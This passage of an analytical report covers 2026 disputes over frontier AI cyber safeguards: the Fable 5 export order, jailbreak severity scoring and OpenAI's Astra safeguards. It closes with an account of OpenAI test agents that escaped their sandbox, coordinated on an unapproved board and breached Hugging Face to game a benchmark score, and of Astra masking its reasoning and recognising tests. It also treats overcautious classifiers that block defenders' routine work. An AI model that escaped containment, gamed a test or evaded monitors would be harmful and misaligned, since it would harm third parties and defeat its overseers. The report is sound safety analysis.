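Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

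A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

No US government had used export powers to restrict an AI model before. The department issued an "is informed" letter, its rules' term for a notice telling a company that a particular export now needs a licence. According to the Harvard Law Review, the law is unsettled on whether a developer exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The Miami Herald reports that the letter relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and that an export control expert said the department had never used that power. In July, the head of the responsible bureau told Congress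 that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had suffered after Anthropic added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos access. Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that these earlier disputes had anything to do with the order.

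The government had apparently raised no objection beforehand. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times, and the Miami Herald's source said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

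The government settled for less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

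The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about variations on it. Blocking 99% of attempts would also be modest protection for anything dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic replies that whatever still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

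Anthropic also wrote that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic published this assessment, not CAISI. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, its view hardly supports the order.

#### Who pays for the false alarms

Anthropic conceded that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained about the old one. In an open letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of them said the safeguards were a source of humour on launch day because people could not get the model to do basic defensive work.

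In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris, the company's founder and the creator of Microsoft's first bug bounty, objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos access, while attackers can use foreign models and models with downloadable weights.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the trade-off. The classifiers send users back to Opus about 5% of the time, and in his view the realistic alternative was for users to have Opus all the time, not for everyone to get Mythos.

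That is a good answer for most users, who get a better model nearly all the time and lose nothing the rest of the time. It is less useful to security staff because the classifiers fire on much of their work. They are no worse off than before the launch, but they get little of the improvement, and those who use the API may get a refusal. Anthropic later relaxed the rule somewhat. Its card for Fable 5.1 indicates that the model allows some vulnerability discovery.

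### What the comparison with weaker models proves

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had unlocked no special capability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws in the demonstration Anthropic had seen as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

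This is a claim about uplift. Anthropic conceded that someone had bypassed a safeguard but argued that the person gained nothing that other tools didn't already offer. That is an inability argument applied to the output the jailbreak released, not to the whole model. It can be sound even though Mythos 5 itself is quite capable, because a jailbreak may release only a small part of what the model can do.

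Moussouris had read the Amazon report and supported this defence. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes what the researchers did as ordinary defensive work on known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. She says turning the results into scripts took several manual steps. She knows the subject well and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report privately. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

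The comparison is convincing about the output in the report. It says much less about what the same technique could release on a harder problem, because easy tasks can't separate a strong model from a weak one. The share of the extra ability that a jailbreak releases could be written as

share released = (J − W) / (S − W)

where *J* is the jailbroken model's score on a set of tasks, *W* the score of the best weaker model that attackers can use, and *S* the strong model's score without safeguards. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 scored 8.8% and Mythos 5 scored 88.4%. If Fable 5 with some jailbreak scored 25% (an invented figure), the jailbreak would have released about a fifth of the difference. If all the models can do a task, *S* and *W* are equal and the formula has no answer. Even a jailbreak that released everything would look harmless on such a task.

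To show that a jailbreak gives no uplift, a developer would therefore need to establish several things:

1. The tasks are hard enough that the unguarded model clearly beats the weaker ones.
2. Skilled people have tried to extend the jailbreak, as the AI Security Institute did when it moved from single answers to longer tasks.
3. The weaker models do as well at a similar cost, with the same tools and number of attempts.
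4. Attackers can really get this help from the weaker models, despite any safeguards on them.
5. The developer repeats the comparison when it learns of a better version of the jailbreak.

Anthropic's evidence is good on the fourth point, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7. Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed or publish a test of the technique on tasks where Mythos 5 has a large lead. Its claim that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities may well be true, but outsiders can't check it from the published results. Amazon and the government haven't published evidence that the technique did more, either.

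The Trajectory Labs result is arguably more worrying than the Amazon report, because exploiting Firefox is a task on which Mythos 5 greatly outperforms Opus 4.8. If the method also worked on Fable 5, it could give users abilities that weaker models on sale lack. But the result took specialists days of work, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card before the order.

A comparison with other models also doesn't show whether those models are safe. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". He was arguing against the export controls. But if weaker models can already do this, matching them is a low standard. Each developer can meet it by pointing to the others while attackers' tools improve overall.

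### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that governments and developers needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber compares the idea with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

The draft has four criteria. The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic published no score for the Amazon jailbreak in the draft, but its criteria can be applied to the public evidence:

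| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help beyond existing tools, especially help that speeds up experts | Zero if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws, but probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models | Low to middling, since it took several manual steps |
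| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Unclear: Amazon found it within two days but reported it privately |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 (informational), regardless of its other scores. The Amazon case would get that rating based on Anthropic's evidence. If a sceptic gave it even one point for capability gain, the other criteria would also count and the level could rise. The rating therefore depends mainly on the comparison with weaker models, which is the part outsiders are least able to check.

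Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak produced one very dangerous vulnerability, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it. This rule limits how far a developer can play down a finding afterwards, but it does not correct an initial capability score that was too low.

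Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, see a conflict of interest in developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. A serious finding damages a developer's reputation, which gives the developer a reason to understate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS framework but want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading eventually. They also praise the channel that Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The channel offers no payment, but it lets anyone report a finding without a confidentiality agreement and publish it once they have coordinated the timing.

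*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes an alternative. It would judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how far it has spread. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, although it matters a great deal for hacking. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak was fairly broad but shallow, because it worked on single questions in more than one area but not reliably on long tasks.

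CNAS also proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. This would provide the outside comparison that the Amazon case lacked.

Anthropic called its framework an early draft and expected it to change, but it appears not to have released a revised version by early December. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a shared standard as only beginning to emerge.

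### Should one jailbreak stop a release?

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, even a narrow jailbreak is alarming because it exposes a weakness in the only barrier between the public and an exceptionally capable model.

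Anthropic replied that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. The point is strong because developers who rely on safeguards already assume that people will find jailbreaks, and claim only that the dangerous ones take enough effort that the developer can step in. That claim is compatible with a narrow jailbreak that unlocks nothing new, but it would fail if a jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level skills with little effort, or if attackers could use one for weeks without being noticed.

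The open letter, by contrast, described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is plausible for finding flaws, where the CyberGym scores are close, but hard to reconcile with the results on exploitation, where Mythos 5 captured 78% of the steps in ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 captured 34%. The order was easier to criticise for relying on a weak jailbreak than for exaggerating what the model could do.

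The government also had a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A developer that relies on safeguards has to repair them when they fail, and Anthropic had planned to do so since 2025. Anthropic may have been right that this jailbreak could wait, but it was judging its own product, and officials had no agreed scale they could use to challenge that judgement.

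Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on a leading model might sometimes be justified, but he wanted a transparent process with consistent standards and said this was not one. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of the House raised concerns about what the new use of export controls meant for the wider AI industry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

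Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with fair and clear procedures. In the meantime, it promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not promise to withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios expected more, saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first.

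## OpenAI's safeguards for a model rated Critical, August and September 2026

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, but did not release it to the public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told officials who they were. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Four weeks later, it announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for hacking.

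### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI treated GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models as High, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so it relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. It also had to show that the models were not Critical, the next threshold up, and for that it still argued that they lacked the necessary capabilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Sol, the strongest of the three. OpenAI had Sol spend several days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work.

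Since February, OpenAI had added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity as Anthropic's probes do and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. It said the new safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It also used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, Sol solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% using the same jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's skill.

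The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, which real attackers cannot see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied.

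OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6 knowing that experts could break its safeguards quickly. The release was still defensible because even someone who got past every safeguard would have had a model, Sol, that failed to complete attacks on well-defended targets. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the layered safeguards were robust enough in practice for the time being.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

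On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In February it had used the same reasoning about the High rating, but had announced it only on the day of release. This time it made the announcement about four weeks before release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. It also held back some large training runs for later versions, and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that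 the model met the Critical threshold and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Because OpenAI announced both judgements at the same time, the rule never required it to halt development completely.

#### The benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results in more detail. Some of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from its own card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
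| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber: attacking current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench: planning and running long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Irregular: evading detection | 56% | 52% |

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, and that result was then the best evidence that it could not run a severe attack. Evasion scores have hardly changed since December 2025, when GPT-5.2-Codex scored 49%.

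Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because the flaws were old enough for the model to have seen them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

OpenAI responded by building a second set from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days during its attempts.

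The scoring alone could explain much of the drop from 100% to 31.5%, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to memory. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. If Astra had a 31.5% chance on each attempt, it would earn full credit on about 85% of the flaws, though the real chances surely vary from flaw to flaw.

#### The browser and the operating system

The strongest evidence came from tests on real targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised Astra for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

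Astra took 29 hours to produce an exploit that escaped the sandbox of a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Opening a single web page file let the attacker run commands on the computer. Astra also took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and get from an ordinary user account to full control.

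This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the flaws were unpublished and the model could not have memorized them. It is less clear that the evidence meets the definition, because the framework refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw Astra break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not into any fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though it could have used these failures to argue that Astra was still below Critical, much as it had used the failures of GPT-5.2-Codex to keep that model below High.

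### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI used the same safeguard layers as for GPT-5.6 and put most of its new effort into the model itself. Astra, trained with new methods, refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary when the company considers an account risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept, and monitoring covers more of the user's activity across conversations. This addresses the split-up campaigns that OpenAI had called "under-studied" in February. It helps only after an account looks risky, so a careful attacker with a new account starts under the ordinary rules.

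OpenAI kept the two-stage monitor it had used since February and added activation classifiers to the first stage. For ordinary users, the monitor is meant to stop exploits that chain several flaws together and large automated searches for flaws. If an account triggers enough alerts, OpenAI can tighten blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account.

#### Daybreak Blue

The last layer determines who may do advanced cyber work. In May, OpenAI had launched Daybreak, a set of tools and access levels for defenders. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes three levels built around GPT-5.5. In August, OpenAI replaced them with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models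 with fewer refusals. OpenAI also offered some members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse risky tasks. Many defenders had been complaining of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name them. Daybreak Blue was to follow once OpenAI was confident in how the safeguards were set. Access to the model without its full cyber capabilities widened much faster. On 3 September OpenAI released it to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic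 had not released Mythos Preview to the public, whereas OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI measured how the Daybreak Blue tier changed the share of requests Astra completed. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run on their own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests beyond what Blue is meant to allow.

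These figures are good news for defenders, and also show what an attacker would gain by taking over a Daybreak account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Blue. It did not report any test of how well this requirement or the vetting keeps attackers out.

### What the 91.5% proves

OpenAI's announcement on 1 September centred on the refusal rate, which it measured with a fixed set of prompts. Other AI models wrote these prompts when OpenAI told them to break its earlier models. The published margin of error, from 88.4% to 94.4%, suggests the set had about 350 prompts. OpenAI tested the model alone, without classifiers or account enforcement.

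The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol favours Astra because, as OpenAI acknowledges, attacks designed to defeat the older models will defeat them more often. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the score isn't due only to Astra recognising attacks from its training. But a fair test of the improvement would also need attackers who had spent as long studying Astra as they had spent on its predecessors.

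Astra was also weaker at refusing jailbreaks about hacking than those about any other subject. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of jailbreaks about biology and violence. The difference is probably because attack is harder to separate from defence in cybersecurity. On undisguised requests from real chats, Astra followed the cyber policy slightly less well than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 0.970 out of 1 against 0.983.

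#### Attackers who try again

A refusal rate of 91.5% means 8.5% of the attacks worked. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The table below extends this calculation. Its last column adds a monitor that misses 19.4% of dangerous content, as GPT-5.6's did on OpenAI's difficult examples.

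| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Astra alone | Astra with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% | 15% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 34% |

*Chance of at least one success, assuming that all attempts and both layers are independent.*

Because of the training, an attacker needs roughly five times as many attempts against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitor raises that number further. Neither layer withstands unlimited attempts, so the protection depends on account enforcement stopping the attacker before an attempt succeeds. OpenAI did not publish how many alerts an account can collect before it loses access, or how long a review takes.

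The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction, and a single refusal rate can't show whether it holds. The 8.5% may be prompts that work every time, in which case an attacker who has one doesn't need to retry. Most requests may also fail however often someone repeats them, so that retrying gains little. A disguise that fools the model may also fool the monitor, which would make the last column too optimistic.

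OpenAI ran a second test that is closer to the real problem. The attackers held whole conversations, adapted to Astra's answers and had several attempts, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. It did better than earlier models. This test also left out the other safeguards, so it shows that one layer improved but not how long the whole system would withstand attack.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argued that serious help with hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will soon give up. This is a good reason to worry less about jailbreaks that work only once, but it does not apply to a universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long task. The AI Security Institute had found several of these in GPT-5.6.

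### What the red teams found

For this reason, the tests of all the safeguards together matter more than the 91.5%. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks that people had reported against earlier models, along with systematic variations on them, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. However, its automated search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and was still testing the protections when it published the card.

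ExploitBench is a good test for a jailbroken Astra because the unrestrained model gets full marks on it and weaker models do not. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic had tested the Amazon jailbreak on tasks that every model could do, so the result revealed little about stronger skills. If a jailbroken Astra scores zero on ExploitBench, the safeguards or the jailbreak must have removed its advantage. Contamination would not undermine that conclusion, because a model that remembers the answers should find the test easier.

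Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock something the policy forbids, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's skill remained.

This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how strong the evidence is. OpenAI reported that the private testers had worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, but did not say how long testers had worked on Astra. The criteria had also changed since July, when testers were looking for any method that produced forbidden output on several examples. Some jailbreaks that counted then might not have counted in September.

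The larger gap is that the system card reports no attempt by the AI Security Institute to break Astra's cyber safeguards, though the institute tested Astra for other purposes. The institute had broken the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, usually within hours. Private testers had also worked on GPT-5.6, and the institute still broke its safeguards. A clean result from private testers alone is therefore weaker evidence than if the institute had also tried and failed.

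#### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and claims only that finding one takes considerable time and effort. Its threat model also covers stolen identities of trusted users, approved users who go beyond their approved work, and attackers who spread a harmful project across several accounts and products. It reports no measurements of how often its safeguards would catch any of these.

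OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights and tightened access to them to prevent theft, but did not state which attackers these controls could keep out.

### Whether the standard of proof rose with the threshold

OpenAI requires safeguards at both thresholds to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It used this phrase for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and Astra, and never attached a number to it. The only way to judge whether the standard rose is to compare the evidence OpenAI accepted each time.

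| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber level | High, as a precaution | High | Critical |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | None reported | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | 200,000 GPU-hours in one measured part |
| Human red teams | Six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours | Findings that OpenAI addressed before launch | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
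| AI Security Institute's attack on cyber safeguards | Universal jailbreak in about ten hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None reported |
| First users | Anyone with an account | Selected partners for two weeks | Selected Daybreak organisations for some days |

OpenAI did more to protect Astra than it had in February, including setting tighter limits on advanced cyber work. The GPU-hours figure for September is lower, but it covers only part of the work, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient, so the drop does not show less effort.

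The published evidence did not grow in the same way. OpenAI set no higher pass mark for a Critical model, gave no estimate of the remaining risk and did not report how quickly it stops attackers. The evidence was thinner in one respect, because the most successful outside attacker was absent.

A Critical model needs better safeguards just to keep the risk from rising. Under Clymer and colleagues' formula, if the damage from a successful misuse grows tenfold, the chance of success has to fall to a tenth to offset it. Astra's failure rate on the fixed jailbreaks was about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that is enough, because the company published no estimate of how much more damage Astra could do, and the fixed jailbreaks test only one layer of the safeguards.

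In July, OpenAI could also support its safety argument for GPT-5.6 by pointing out that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that it could not finish an attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI warned that this advantage for defenders might narrow. By the September release of Astra, the advantage had largely disappeared, so OpenAI's argument depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

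OpenAI's fuller internal report may contain the missing estimates, but outsiders again have only the summary. OpenAI deserves credit for its caution in rating Astra Critical, but that caution doesn't support the claim about the safeguards.

OpenAI again argued from inability for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, which it released on 22 September and rated High rather than Critical. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts on the newer set of browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra.

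### The Hugging Face attack

All of these arguments assume that somebody is trying to misuse the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company without anyone asking them to.

On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known flaws into working exploits. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, reports that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. The experiments used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that most of the later activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

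OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the usual monitoring for agents leaving their test environment was off too. The attack then went as follows:

1. The agents found a zero-day in Artifactory, the software that supplied code packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet.
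2. They took over an unrelated company's public system for running code and worked from there.
3. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.
4. They uploaded a dataset that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and collected passwords and keys there.

Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says agents had already used Artifactory to communicate with each other in May and caused an outage there in early July.

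The agents were trying to get a better score. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", even though it broke into the company's servers.

#### Why safeguards against misusers didn't apply

In a safeguard argument, a developer identifies the people it means to stop and the help it means to deny them. Here the user was OpenAI and the request was legitimate, so there was no outsider to vet, account to ban or jailbreak to fix. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't help much when the request is harmless but the model uses a harmful method to carry it out.

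OpenAI later tested its production safeguards on the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. That may be true, but they were not in use at the time. Developers have to switch safeguards off to find out how dangerous a model is, so the most capable models do some of their riskiest work with the least protection. A safety case for customer use does not cover this testing.

The problem grows with the model's skill. OpenAI built a test from 22 pieces of software similar to those that help contain its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one of them and Astra into ten. OpenAI notes that its real systems surround such software with further layers of protection. Still, a developer can no longer argue that a model acting on its own is harmless because it lacks the skill to escape. The developer has to show that the model won't try to escape, or that someone will stop it in time.

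For Astra, OpenAI made this second kind of risk part of its safety argument. It trained the model to respect limits on its work and built new tests of whether it would, including one modelled on the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted system in more than half of those trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra, so a separate system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. But Astra was better than its predecessors at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. It also often recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. In simulated exercises by the AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and very rarely when they prohibited it. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor may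 miss such behaviour or react only after damage is done.

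## Outside checks, open-weight models and a pause in releases, autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November. Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them.

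### Fable 5.1: a stronger model behind similar safeguards

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was no better than earlier models at finding flaws but clearly better at exploiting them. The table includes Opus 5, which Anthropic offers to everyone with lighter cyber safeguards.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found at least a crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took over the program's execution | 4 times | 13 times | 17 times |
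| Firefox 147: full working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Anthropic kept the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack. It added that the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

Because of the added skill, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, so the classifiers deliberately block some harmless and borderline requests. It now lets any user ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, because people who lack the source code are more often attackers. Anthropic expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch, but more than Opus 5 produces.

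The new permission makes it harder to accept Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. As with Fable 5, Anthropic based that claim on the classifiers having fired in all its cyber capability tests. But those tests involve requests for exploits, which the classifiers are supposed to stop. Fable 5.1 itself answers requests only for flaws in source code. The right comparison for that work is Opus 5, which is also permitted to do it and found flaws about as often. The permission therefore probably gave attackers little that was new, but only because Anthropic already offered them a model that could do the same.

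Anthropic's automated attacker was about as successful against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. That is slightly worse than it sounds, because anyone who gets through now reaches a more capable model. The classifiers also flagged nearly every request in Anthropic's set of harmful requests, so that test can't show whether the next version is better or worse.

#### Exploits built with a second model

Trajectory Labs, one of three outside testers named in the card's cyber section, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic dismissed one of these, in which the model had found and repaired a flaw, as permitted use.

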